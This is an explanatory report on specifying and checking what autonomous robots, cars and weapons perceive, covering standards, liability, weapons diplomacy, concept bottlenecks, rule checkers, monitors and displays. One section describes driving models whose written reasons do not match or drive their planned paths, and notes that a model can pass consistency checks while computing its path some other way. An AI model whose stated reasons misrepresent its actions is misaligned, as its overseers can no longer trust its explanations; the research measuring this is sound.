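In one scenario, an intruder enters, tries to steal an object and leaves. The procurer sets limits on where the intruder comes in, how fast they move and where the object is, and the robot succeeds if it detects 80% of such intruders. For ordinary patrols, the procurer allows one false alarm in every *n* patrols, but Grimm and colleagues do not give a value for *n*.

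The choice of *n* matters a great deal when intruders are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot raises a false alarm on 1% of patrols without an intruder, and that one patrol in 1,000 has one. In 100,000 patrols, there would be 100 intruders, of whom the robot would detect 80. The other 99,900 patrols would produce 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

80 / (80 + 999) ≈ 7%.

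A manager who had read only "80% detection, 1% false alarms" would probably expect most alarms to be real. Still, it may be acceptable for only 7% of them to be real. At three patrols a night, 1,000 patrols take about eleven months, and checking ten false alarms in that time is little work for a good chance of catching a thief. If the robot made 60 patrols a night and intruders came no more often, there would be about four false alarms a week, only about one alarm in 250 would be real, and a guard might well stop responding. The specification therefore needs numbers for how often each event occurs. Grimm and colleagues ask for likelihoods, but their example gives only "low" and "medium".

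If the robot completes 300 patrols without a false alarm, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it raises false alarms on less than about 1% of patrols. To test detection, somebody has to play the intruder. If the robot detects 16 of 20 actors, its true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Grimm and colleagues expect developers to run most tests in simulation, which they consider better than nothing. But a simulated person gives off whatever infrared pattern the programmer thinks is realistic, so simulation is better for finding faulty logic than faulty detection.

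### Standards for vehicles

Car makers already write descriptions of this kind, on a much larger scale. The International Organization for Standardization's 2023 standard, ISO 34503, gives them a common vocabulary for the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions a system is meant to handle. It groups these conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as surrounding traffic). The resulting description resembles the patrol robot's list of assumptions, but lacks the column that explains how the machine will detect each condition.

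ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning dangers that arise even though no part has broken. Uber's one-second pause before braking is an example, because the software did what its designers intended. The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are dangerous. Developers try to make the known dangerous scenarios safe through redesign, and they search for unknown ones through analysis and driving. They also have to consider gaps in the specification and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road, so the standard deals with both halves of the mental-model gap.

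UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020, and Koopman led the drafting. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the patrol robot, the main claim might be that it will not injure anyone it approaches. That claim depends on narrower ones, for example that the robot detects people in time to stop and that its brakes work on a dusty floor. The unit test for "person" would be evidence for the claim about detection. UL 4600 also contains long lists of hazards and past mistakes, and developers must address each item or justify leaving it out. It doesn't set a minimum score for pedestrian detectors.

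Grimm and colleagues hoped that test data would eventually become a standard too. Developers would label shared collections of test cases with the human terms they were meant to test and add new failures as they occurred, much as standards bodies revise the rules for cribs and car seats after an unexpected accident. But companies pay a lot to collect such data and have little reason to give it to competitors.

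### Turning "heavy rain" into a number

Suppose a developer wants to keep a car out of heavy rain. Heavy rain is usually defined by the rate of rainfall, but the threshold varies. The American Meteorological Society calls rain heavy above 7.6 mm an hour, while Britain's Met Office sets the threshold at 4 mm an hour for rain other than showers. At 5 mm an hour, the car could drive under the American definition but not under the British one.

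The developer must also decide where to measure the rain and over what period. A cloudburst that lasts two minutes at 60 mm an hour drops only 2 mm of water, so if the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly total looks like light rain. A windscreen sensor responds almost at once, but it detects water on the glass. It shines infrared light into the glass and measures how much comes back, which falls when drops on the outside let some of the light escape. Spray from a lorry can have the same effect after the rain has stopped.

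Rain is dangerous partly because it shortens the distance at which the car can detect things. The developer could therefore set a limit on that distance instead. A car that travels at *v* metres per second, reacts after *t* seconds and then brakes at *a* metres per second squared needs this distance to stop:

d = vt + v²/2a

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², a self-driving car needs about 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 60 metres from 80 km/h. Suppose that in tests at a certain rate of rainfall it reliably detects a pedestrian in dark clothes from 45 metres. It could then drive at up to about 68 km/h in that rain. "Heavy rain" would mean rain in which the car can't reliably detect a pedestrian from far enough away to stop, so the rate of rainfall that counts as heavy would depend on the car's speed.

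This definition relates more directly to the danger than a rainfall rate does, and engineers can test it. It still depends on what counts as "reliably" and on how well the test dummy stands in for a pedestrian. It also leaves out other things that people associate with heavy rain, such as flooding. A road can stay flooded long after the rain ends, and a car that checks only how far away it can detect a pedestrian might drive into the water.

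### People as the yardstick

Somebody also has to decide how good the detection should be. Boyue Caroline Hu, Rick Salay, Krzysztof Czarnecki and colleagues proposed human performance as the standard in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020) and developed the idea in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022). Their rule is that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the machine's either.

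To apply the rule, researchers take ordinary photographs and gradually alter them, for example by darkening or blurring them. They score how much each picture has visibly changed, using a formula based on a model of human vision. They then ask people to identify what is in the pictures, and find the largest change at which people do about as well as they did on the originals. The machine must cope with every change up to that limit.

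Hu and colleagues define two versions of the requirement. In one, the machine's accuracy must not fall as the pictures change. In the other, its answers must stay the same, whether or not they were right to begin with. The second version needs no correct labels, so developers can check it on large collections of unlabelled pictures. The researchers gathered data from about 2,000 people on eight kinds of alteration, tested 13 image classifiers and found weaknesses that existing test methods had missed.

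This approach is attractive because it replaces an arbitrary threshold with a measured one and targets the failures that surprise people most. A driver who can easily see a pedestrian through mist will expect the car to detect the pedestrian too. But a classifier that is right only 60% of the time could satisfy both versions of the requirement by doing equally badly on the altered pictures, so developers need a separate requirement for accuracy on the original pictures.

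The method also tests only the alterations that researchers think of. Darkening or blurring a whole photograph wouldn't have revealed the trouble with reflective strips, although a set of pictures with varied clothing might have. People are also a poor standard for some tasks. They see badly on unlit roads, where radar or lidar can do much better, so human performance is a sensible minimum but shouldn't be the target. The experiments used single pictures, so they are a better guide to requirements for "pedestrian" than for "closed lane" or "officer directing traffic".

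### Do the documents prevent failures?

There is little evidence that writing paired descriptions reduces faults. Grimm and colleagues report no trial of their method. A useful trial would involve giving several teams the same robot and task, asking half of them to write the paired descriptions, and counting the faults that remained. The patrol example shows that the method can expose a fault in a specification, but the method's creators chose the example and knew where to look for the fault.

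The evidence on safety cases isn't much better. Leveson observed in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that most papers on the subject explained how to write a safety case or gave opinions, without establishing whether safety cases worked. She also warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is.

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was supposed to have identified such dangers. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the document was full of errors and had missed the main hazards. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The example shows that a completed safety case is weak evidence that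 anyone has looked hard for hazards. One bad example doesn't prove that safety cases are useless, and Haddon-Cave wanted to improve them rather than abolish them.

Developers may also leave out a system's limitations, the most useful part of a description. *What's Documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined about 32,000 "model cards", the descriptions published with machine-learning models on the website Hugging Face, and found that the limitations section was among those developers filled in least often. These cards are mostly voluntary, so they are only a rough guide to what a car maker would write for a regulator.

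The data on whether written lists prevent mistakes are better in surgery. Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals introduced a safety checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 Ontario hospitals that had adopted such checklists and found a fall too small to distinguish from chance. One plausible explanation is that the original hospitals trained their staff and cared about the result, while some of the later ones only completed the checklist as a formality. If so, a concept-to-sensor table is likely to help a team that uses it to argue about what the robot should do, but to do little for one that fills it in after the software is finished.

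### No list covers an open world

A sceptic can object that this approach is hopeless outside a warehouse, because a street contains things nobody has thought to list and each new entry brings more terms that need definitions. Waymo's incomplete remedies for roadworks support this objection.

Developers can at least estimate how much is missing. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a method that works for species of butterfly as well as for traffic cones:

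chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (all cases seen)

Suppose a fleet has passed 10,000 sets of roadworks, and 40 kinds of arrangement occurred only once. The chance that the next set is of a new kind is then about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. At that rate, a fleet that passes 5,000 sets a day would initially meet about 20 unfamiliar arrangements every day, though most would probably be harmless. The estimate depends on how the analyst divides arrangements into kinds, and it fails if road crews change their methods.

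A list can't guarantee safety on a public road, as the objection says, but it can still be useful. Several of the failures in Waymo's recalls and the crash investigations involved things that any driver could have named beforehand, such as pedestrians away from crossings, trucks turning across a highway and school buses with their lights flashing. Going through such a list row by row takes little effort compared with the harm a gap could cause on the road. For cases that nobody listed, the developer needs an entry that states how the machine will detect that an assumption no longer holds and what it will do then. For example, the patrol robot raises an alarm when it can't view enough of the building.

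### Fault as a failure to educate

Written descriptions could also matter in court. Under American negligence law, a company generally pays for an injury only if it failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. Lawyers often express the test as an inequality. The company was negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden B was less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

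B < P × L

Suppose testing the patrol robot by moonlight would have cost $5,000, and that without the test there was a 1% chance of an injury costing $1 million. The expected loss, P × L, is $10,000, which is more than the test would have cost, so the developer should have run it. But this calculation assumes somebody could have foreseen that moonlight might matter. If a machine behaves in a way that nobody could reasonably have predicted, the victim may get no compensation.

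Smart and colleagues try to close this gap by changing what counts as the fault. Developers can foresee that errors will occur, even if they can't foresee each one, and they control how thoroughly they test a system and how clearly they explain its limits. A company would therefore be at fault for failing to test or failing to educate the others involved, along the lines of the four failure types. Procurers owe developers a clear description of the task, and developers owe procurers a list of known weaknesses, which procurers must pass on to users.

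The warnings must be specific to be useful. If tests show that a car behaves predictably on paved roads but not on grass, the developer can keep it on paved roads, or warn users about grass if the risk is small enough. A general warning that the car may behave unpredictably gives users no guidance and, as Smart and colleagues point out, leaves them to accept a large risk.

The main alternative is strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault and applied in the Benavides case. David Vladeck, a law professor, argued for it in *Machines Without Principals* (2014), and Smart and colleagues quote his four reasons. First, people injured through no fault of their own deserve compensation. Second, the companies can absorb the cost or spread it among their customers through prices. Third, everyone avoids the expense of arguing about fault when nobody can establish it. Fourth, a predictable rule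 may encourage innovation more than a "quixotic search for" fault.

Vladeck's side is strongest when the injured person is a bystander. A manual can teach a driver what a car fails to detect, but Elaine Herzberg and the couple beside the parked SUV in Key Largo never received one. An injured pedestrian would also have to find out which test a company had omitted, and the company holds the records. Smart and colleagues don't claim that their theory is always better, and they find the arguments for strict liability compelling in some contexts.

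The two approaches can work together. Strict liability could determine whether the victim is compensated, while the education theory could help divide the cost between a sensor maker that hid a weakness and a procurer that ignored a warning. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to fix a fault that they could otherwise just disclose.

Any rule based on companies' records could discourage cautious companies from keeping them. Grimm and colleagues want developers to write down known failures as proof of good faith, but the same list could help a victim's lawyer prove that the company had foreseen the danger. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, could make concealing such records worse for a company than having kept them. It covers software, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and lets courts presume that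 a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to.

### What the user of a weapon must understand

Nobody can educate the people an autonomous weapon might hit, so those who build and launch it must understand it. Much of this work resembles filling in the patrol robot's table. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, humans choose the criteria that define a category of targets before launch. They also build the target profile and set the confidence required for a match.

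In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets out what users need to know. A weapon's performance depends on whether its target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, how accurately the sensor detects what the profile requires, how reliably the software triggers a strike, and how accurately the strike lands. A user who can't understand, predict or explain the weapon's output can't direct it at a lawful target, and the ICRC compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". The ICRC has particular doubts about weapons that keep learning after launch and about complex swarms.

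The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the individual target, the exact time or the exact place. The ICRC concludes that before commanders switch the weapon on, they must assess every strike it could make in the area and period in which it is active. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual target, so a commander can't fully meet it at activation. If that is right, even a commander who understands the target profile perfectly can't fully meet the duty at that point.

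The ICRC doesn't think that understanding is enough. A soldier can understand a landmine completely and still have no way to make it spare a farmer. Objects pose the same problem, since a bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops and a civilian vehicle again an hour later, with the same shape and heat. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) therefore proposed banning weapons with a target profile that represents people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This seems a stronger safeguard than an instruction to study the profile, since it removes many of the cases in which the profile can't capture the legal distinction.

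The working paper was a contribution to talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with 128 member states. The duty to understand entered those talks gradually. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) proposed a legal obligation on users to understand their systems, and a ban on systems whose triggering conditions nobody can effectively understand. In February 2025, Article 36 (2025) complained that the negotiating text still lacked a clear requirement of this kind.

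The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) included a paragraph on understanding by December 2025. Under it, states "should" make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, through realistic testing and through training for commanders and operators, and should provide interfaces that operators can understand. The text did not use the term "target profile". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed the paragraph but wanted the text to cover predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability again. The July 2026 draft included all four, according to the ICRC's working paper.

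The experts' chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) said all 128 states had agreed on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. The ICRC objected to omissions in the July draft but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

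The review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November did not start those negotiations. Decisions there require consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names only Russia as blocking formal talks. Russia argued that existing law already covers such weapons, while the United States favoured voluntary rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

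The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Even a binding version might leave outsiders knowing little about any particular weapon. Under the December 2025 text, states were to review the legality of new weapons but were only encouraged to share their review practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. A commander might then receive a full account of a target profile that nobody outside the armed forces and the manufacturer could check.

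## Technical methods: readable concepts, rule checks and displays

A table that pairs "person" with an infrared blob describes a robot before it starts work. Engineers have also tried to make a machine's representations readable while it runs, check them against rules written in human terms, and show them to people nearby. The evidence for these methods comes mostly from benchmarks and simulators.

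### Concept bottlenecks

An ordinary neural network gets from an image to a decision through thousands of numbers that have no names. A concept bottleneck model has to go through a short list of named ones:

image → concepts → decision

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, scores each concept from 0 to 1 for an image x. The second, f, is simpler and computes the output, f(g(x)), from those scores alone. Anyone who disagrees with a score can replace it and run f again without retraining the model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested this design on knee X-rays and photographs of birds.

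Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptTree*, applied the idea to a robot picking its next step in kitchen tasks. A large model trained on images and text labelled the training pictures with yes-or-no answers for concepts such as "bread inside microwave". A decision tree then learned which step to take from the concept scores. In one case the bread was already in the microwave, but the robot was about to open the door. The score for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, below the tree's threshold of 0.578, so the tree followed the branch for bread that was somewhere else. When the researchers changed the score to 1, the robot's next step changed to the correct one, closing the door.

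Few methods give an engineer such an exact diagnosis. But a person would probably read the score of 0.555 as a weak yes, while the tree classified it as a no, because the concept has a human name but a learned numerical cutoff.

The researchers measured how far the robot got through each task before its first wrong step. With a memory of the previous step, it got 95% of the way through a task with iced cola and 37% of the way through brewing coffee. A general vision-language model that picked the steps directly got 20% and 5% of the way. Readable concepts therefore don't have to reduce performance, though the coffee results varied widely between runs. The robot can represent only the concepts and steps that people listed in advance.

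### When a score means more than its name

If "bread inside microwave" scores 0.91 when the door is open and 0.97 when it is shut, a reader would take both as a yes, but the second part of the model can learn to infer the door's position from the difference. Researchers call this leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as accuracy that the concepts can't account for. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time but the best possible decisions from the true concepts would be right 85% of the time, the leakage is five percentage points.

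Leakage can make a correction introduce a new error. Someone who changes 0.91 to 1, meaning only that the bread is definitely in the microwave, also changes the hidden signal about the door. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a training penalty to remove information unrelated to the named concept. The penalty may also reduce accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that forcing a model to decide from its concepts alone can make it much less accurate, as one would expect when the list omits something the task needs.

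Leakage scores can also mislead. They compare how much a predicted concept reveals about the final answer with how much its true value would reveal. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines them for individual concepts, which could help developers find the misleading names. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard bottleneck scored 0.052, a probabilistic version 0.108 and a third design 0.002. The third design has the best score only because it gets its answer from the image and not from its concepts.

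*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies, with 705 people in total, of whether readable concepts help people make decisions. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent. They were right 76% of the time without help, 81% when they saw the answer of a model that was itself right about 80% of the time, and 83% when they also saw the model's concepts. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. The concepts did help when the model was wrong, as people who saw them were right 68% of the time, against 55% for those who saw only the answer. Across both studies, the model helped most when the task seemed hard, the concepts were easy to identify and people tried changing them.

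A driver in traffic has no time to edit concept scores, so in driving the method would mainly help engineers after a failure. Engineers can also look for concepts in a driving model already trained without a bottleneck. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) did this and found that the models' decisions often depended on learned correlations that may not reflect causes.

### Checking a traffic rule on a graph

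Traffic laws refer to lanes, vehicles and junctions, while a car's sensors produce pixels and points. Woodlief's 2025 University of Virginia dissertation, *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Autonomous Vehicle Requirements and Complex Sensor Data*, proposes connecting the two with scene graphs. A scene graph lists the things around the car and the relations between them, such as "the van is in lane 1" or "the stop sign controls lane 2". Software can then check a rule by searching the graph.

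Virginia forbids drivers to follow another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable". In this simplified example, a self-driving car changes lanes between two moments.

| | First moment | Second moment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | In lane 1 | In lane 2 |
| Van | In lane 1 | In lane 1 |
| SUV | In lane 2 | In lane 2 |
| "Too close" relation | Car to van | Car to SUV |

A crude rule might report a violation whenever the car is too close to something at two moments in a row. It would report one here, although the car hasn't followed anybody. Woodlief and three colleagues fix this in *Scene Flow Specifications* (2025) by making the rule keep track of which vehicle it is about:

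¬(tooClose(e) ∧ X tooClose(e))

Here e is any one vehicle, X means "at the next moment", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". "Too close" is true and then false for the van, and false and then true for the SUV, so neither vehicle triggers a violation. If the car had stayed behind the van, both parts would have been true for the van and the software would have reported a violation.

The researchers found 114 sections of Virginia's driving code that apply to autonomous vehicles, and could express 110 of them this way. The earlier method in *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs* (Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, 2023) could express 87. In 30 simulated runs with three research driving systems, the new checker detected 34 failures to yield at junctions.

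Someone still has to turn the law's words into numbers. The researchers first defined "following" as staying too close for 2.5 seconds, which none of the simulated vehicles did. They then tried half a second, which they admit is unreasonably strict. The checker also flagged three cars for going out of turn at a junction because they had stopped several metres behind the line, which its definition did not count as arriving.

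These experiments took their graphs from the simulator, which records the position of every object. In *Correcting Autonomous Vehicle Behavior to Ensure Rule Compliance*, Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues also built graphs from camera images and let the checker override the car, for example by braking when it was about to drive past a stop sign. The table gives the average number of infractions per run over 50 runs.

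| Driving system | Infraction | No checker | Perfect graph | Graph from cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Stop sign | 1.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Interfuser | Red light | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Interfuser | Hitting a pedestrian | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Pylot | Red light | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

With cameras, the checker kept most of its benefit for stop signs but lost nearly all of it for red lights, probably because the perception software had trouble detecting distant lights. If a light is missing from the graph, the red-light rule never applies. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software never labelled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian, so a pedestrian rule that relied on its labels would not have applied.

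A checker with its own perception software can catch some of the main system's errors, provided the two don't fail on the same things, but the limits of any camera they share will affect both.

Speed is another difficulty. When the checker in *Scene Flow Specifications* ran its rules in parallel, it finished within half a second for 99.6% of frames, but the slowest took 13 seconds, and these times exclude building the graph. The work grows with the number of road users, so the checker is slowest at busy junctions, where drivers most need to yield correctly. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025), which describes a similar monitor, says that its method of comparing graphs needs to be replaced before cars can use the monitor while driving.

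### Driving models that give reasons

Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, write a reason before they plan a path. For example, a model might write that it will move right because a stopped truck is blocking the left of the lane. Developers usually train these models in two stages. The model first learns to imitate recorded human driving with written annotations. It then generates many paths of its own, and reinforcement learning rewards those closest to what the human driver did.

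Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, point out that this second stage trains the words only indirectly. They compared two versions of a model from Nvidia's Alpamayo family, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. A human annotator judged the reasons in 200 samples. The later version often planned better paths even when its reasons stayed the same or got worse.

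Developers can also reward a model directly when its words match its path. *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists Alpamayo-R1 among the models trained this way, although the version that other researchers tested had apparently completed only the first stage of training.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) left the camera images unchanged and rewrote the model's reason to state a different decision. If the reason controls the path, the path should change. They subtracted the change caused by rewording the reason without altering its meaning, and for scale they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. They also checked whether the models went left when they had written "left". These are the results for three models on the same set of recorded drives.

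| Model | Average shift after rewriting the decision | After deleting the reason | After blanking the cameras | Ended up on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's words usually matched its path, but changing the words had little effect on the path. Deleting them had more effect than reversing them. The words and the path may both come from the image, so the words could describe the path well without causing it. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to a rewritten decision, but its stated direction predicted where it would end up no better than chance.

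That last comparison may underrate Alpamayo. A car that moves left around an obstacle can be back in the middle of its lane a few seconds later, or further right if the road bends right. AutoVLA was tested on a different set of drives, where its left and right paths ended about seven metres apart. Many of these were probably turns at junctions, which are much easier to score.

Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that a model had named as its reason, such as the stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, so the stated reasons depend on the scene. But the new path didn't always match the manoeuvre that the new reason described.

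The reason a driving model states for its actions can be a useful warning sign even when it is unreliable. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which proposes checking that a car's stated reasons match its path as it drives, cites an experiment in which Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor input. The planned path changed 5.3 times as much when the stated reason changed as when it didn't. A monitor can use that pattern whether or not the change in reason caused the change in path.

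Better training helps somewhat. Foutter and colleagues trained a second model to score whether the driving model's reasons fit the image and follow from one another, then rewarded the driving model for high scores. By their measure, its reasons became 4% more faithful than with existing methods of matching words to actions, and 18% more faithful than with training on the path alone. It also responded 1.6 times as well to artificially altered scenes with rare hazards. The researchers acknowledge that a model can pass all these consistency checks and still compute its path in some other way.

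### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A car can face unfamiliar conditions because it has left its operational design domain, for example by driving off the mapped area, or because it has met something its training data didn't prepare it for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) stresses that these are different. A taxi approved for city streets in daylight would still be within its domain if it met a horse-drawn carriage there at noon, but its classifier might never have been trained on pictures of one.

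A car can easily detect that it has left its domain when the limit is a place or a speed, for example by comparing its position with a map. A limit such as "heavy rain" is harder to check. To detect unfamiliar objects, a monitor typically measures how much the new input, or the network's response to it, differs from the training examples, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor for unreliable perception within the domain and assumes that a separate monitor detects when the car leaves it.

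Developers rarely seem to publish false alarm and miss rates for such monitors on public roads, so the clearest figures come from image benchmarks. Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) set their monitors to raise a false alarm on 5% of familiar pictures. A simple monitor that used the classifier's confidence missed 34.7% of unfamiliar pictures, and their improved version missed 4.3%. The pictures were small, and the familiar and unfamiliar ones came from separate collections, so they were probably easier to tell apart than a carriage and a van at dusk.

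Even the improved version would be unusable in a car without changes. At ten checks a second, a 5% false alarm rate means a false alarm every two seconds on average. Developers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but this delays its reaction. They can also raise the threshold and accept more misses.

Monitors can't catch some errors, whatever the alarm threshold. A monitor that uses the same readings as the classifier can't flag a pedestrian whose readings match those of an empty road. The system must also respond sensibly to what it detects. The Waymo car that drove into floodwater had already detected that the road might be impassable.

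### What a display should show

Most warning lights come on only when the machine detects its own problem. A car that has missed a pedestrian can't warn the driver about it. So a display should also help people notice errors that the machine can't detect. For example, if the screen continuously shows every person the car has detected, a driver can notice that the road worker ahead is missing from it.

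Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) give the closest support for this rule in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*. They recommend displays that let people quickly spot that something is wrong, even if they can't tell what. They favour icons and alerts that appear when needed for simple, predictable situations, and continuous information that is always on the screen for complex, uncertain ones. They drew their advice from 120 articles and revised it after feedback from 21 designers, so it is informed opinion more than a tested result.

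By this standard, the Patriot crew in 2003 had the wrong kind of display, because a missile symbol doesn't show how well the aircraft's flight path matched that category or what other categories it might have matched.

*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) summarises the mixed results of experiments with car displays. Showing the car's planned path increased trust. Showing the predicted paths of other road users increased the mental effort required. Colouring in the objects the car had detected made people more aware of the situation without changing their trust or mental effort.

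Two experiments on showing the car's uncertainty seem to conflict. In one, a simple symbol with human features raised both awareness and trust. In the other, by Helldin and colleagues, abstract bars lowered trust, but drivers took control sooner. The second result may be better for safety, because drivers ought to trust a car less when it is uncertain, and extra trust is useful only if the car is reliable enough to justify it.

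None of these studies directly tested whether drivers notice when a pedestrian is missing from the display. People are generally worse at noticing an absence than a flashing light. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes two seconds to notice that a mark is missing travels 28 metres in that time. A driver comparing the screen with the road is also looking away from the road half the time. Projecting the marks onto the windscreen, over the objects themselves, would avoid this.

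### Which methods narrow which half of the gap

The table compares what each method does for the machine's half of the mental-model gap and for the human half.

| Method | Machine half | Human half | Use in products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottlenecks | Helps engineers find and correct errors | Helps if the scores mean what their names suggest | None known |
| Scene-graph rule checks | Corrects some actions, if perception is right | Little direct effect on users | None known; tests in simulation |
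| Stated reasons | Small gains in training so far | Can widen it when the reason doesn't match the action | Unclear |
| Operating-condition monitors | Keeps the car away from some situations it handles badly | Helps if the car explains why it is stopping | Yes, for limits such as location |
| Displays | No effect | Can narrow it, if people look and understand | Yes |

Super Cruise and Waymo's taxis enforce limits on where they drive. Waymo uses a model trained on images and text, but that doesn't mean anyone gets a reason for what its cars do.

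Tesla's and Waymo's cars both have screens that show the road users around them. The screen can reassure Waymo passengers or help them understand a delay, but only a Tesla driver can take the wheel if somebody is missing from it. Many of the Autopilot users in the IIHS survey were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving even though they had such a screen. The survey had no comparison group of Tesla drivers without one, so the share might have been higher without the screen.
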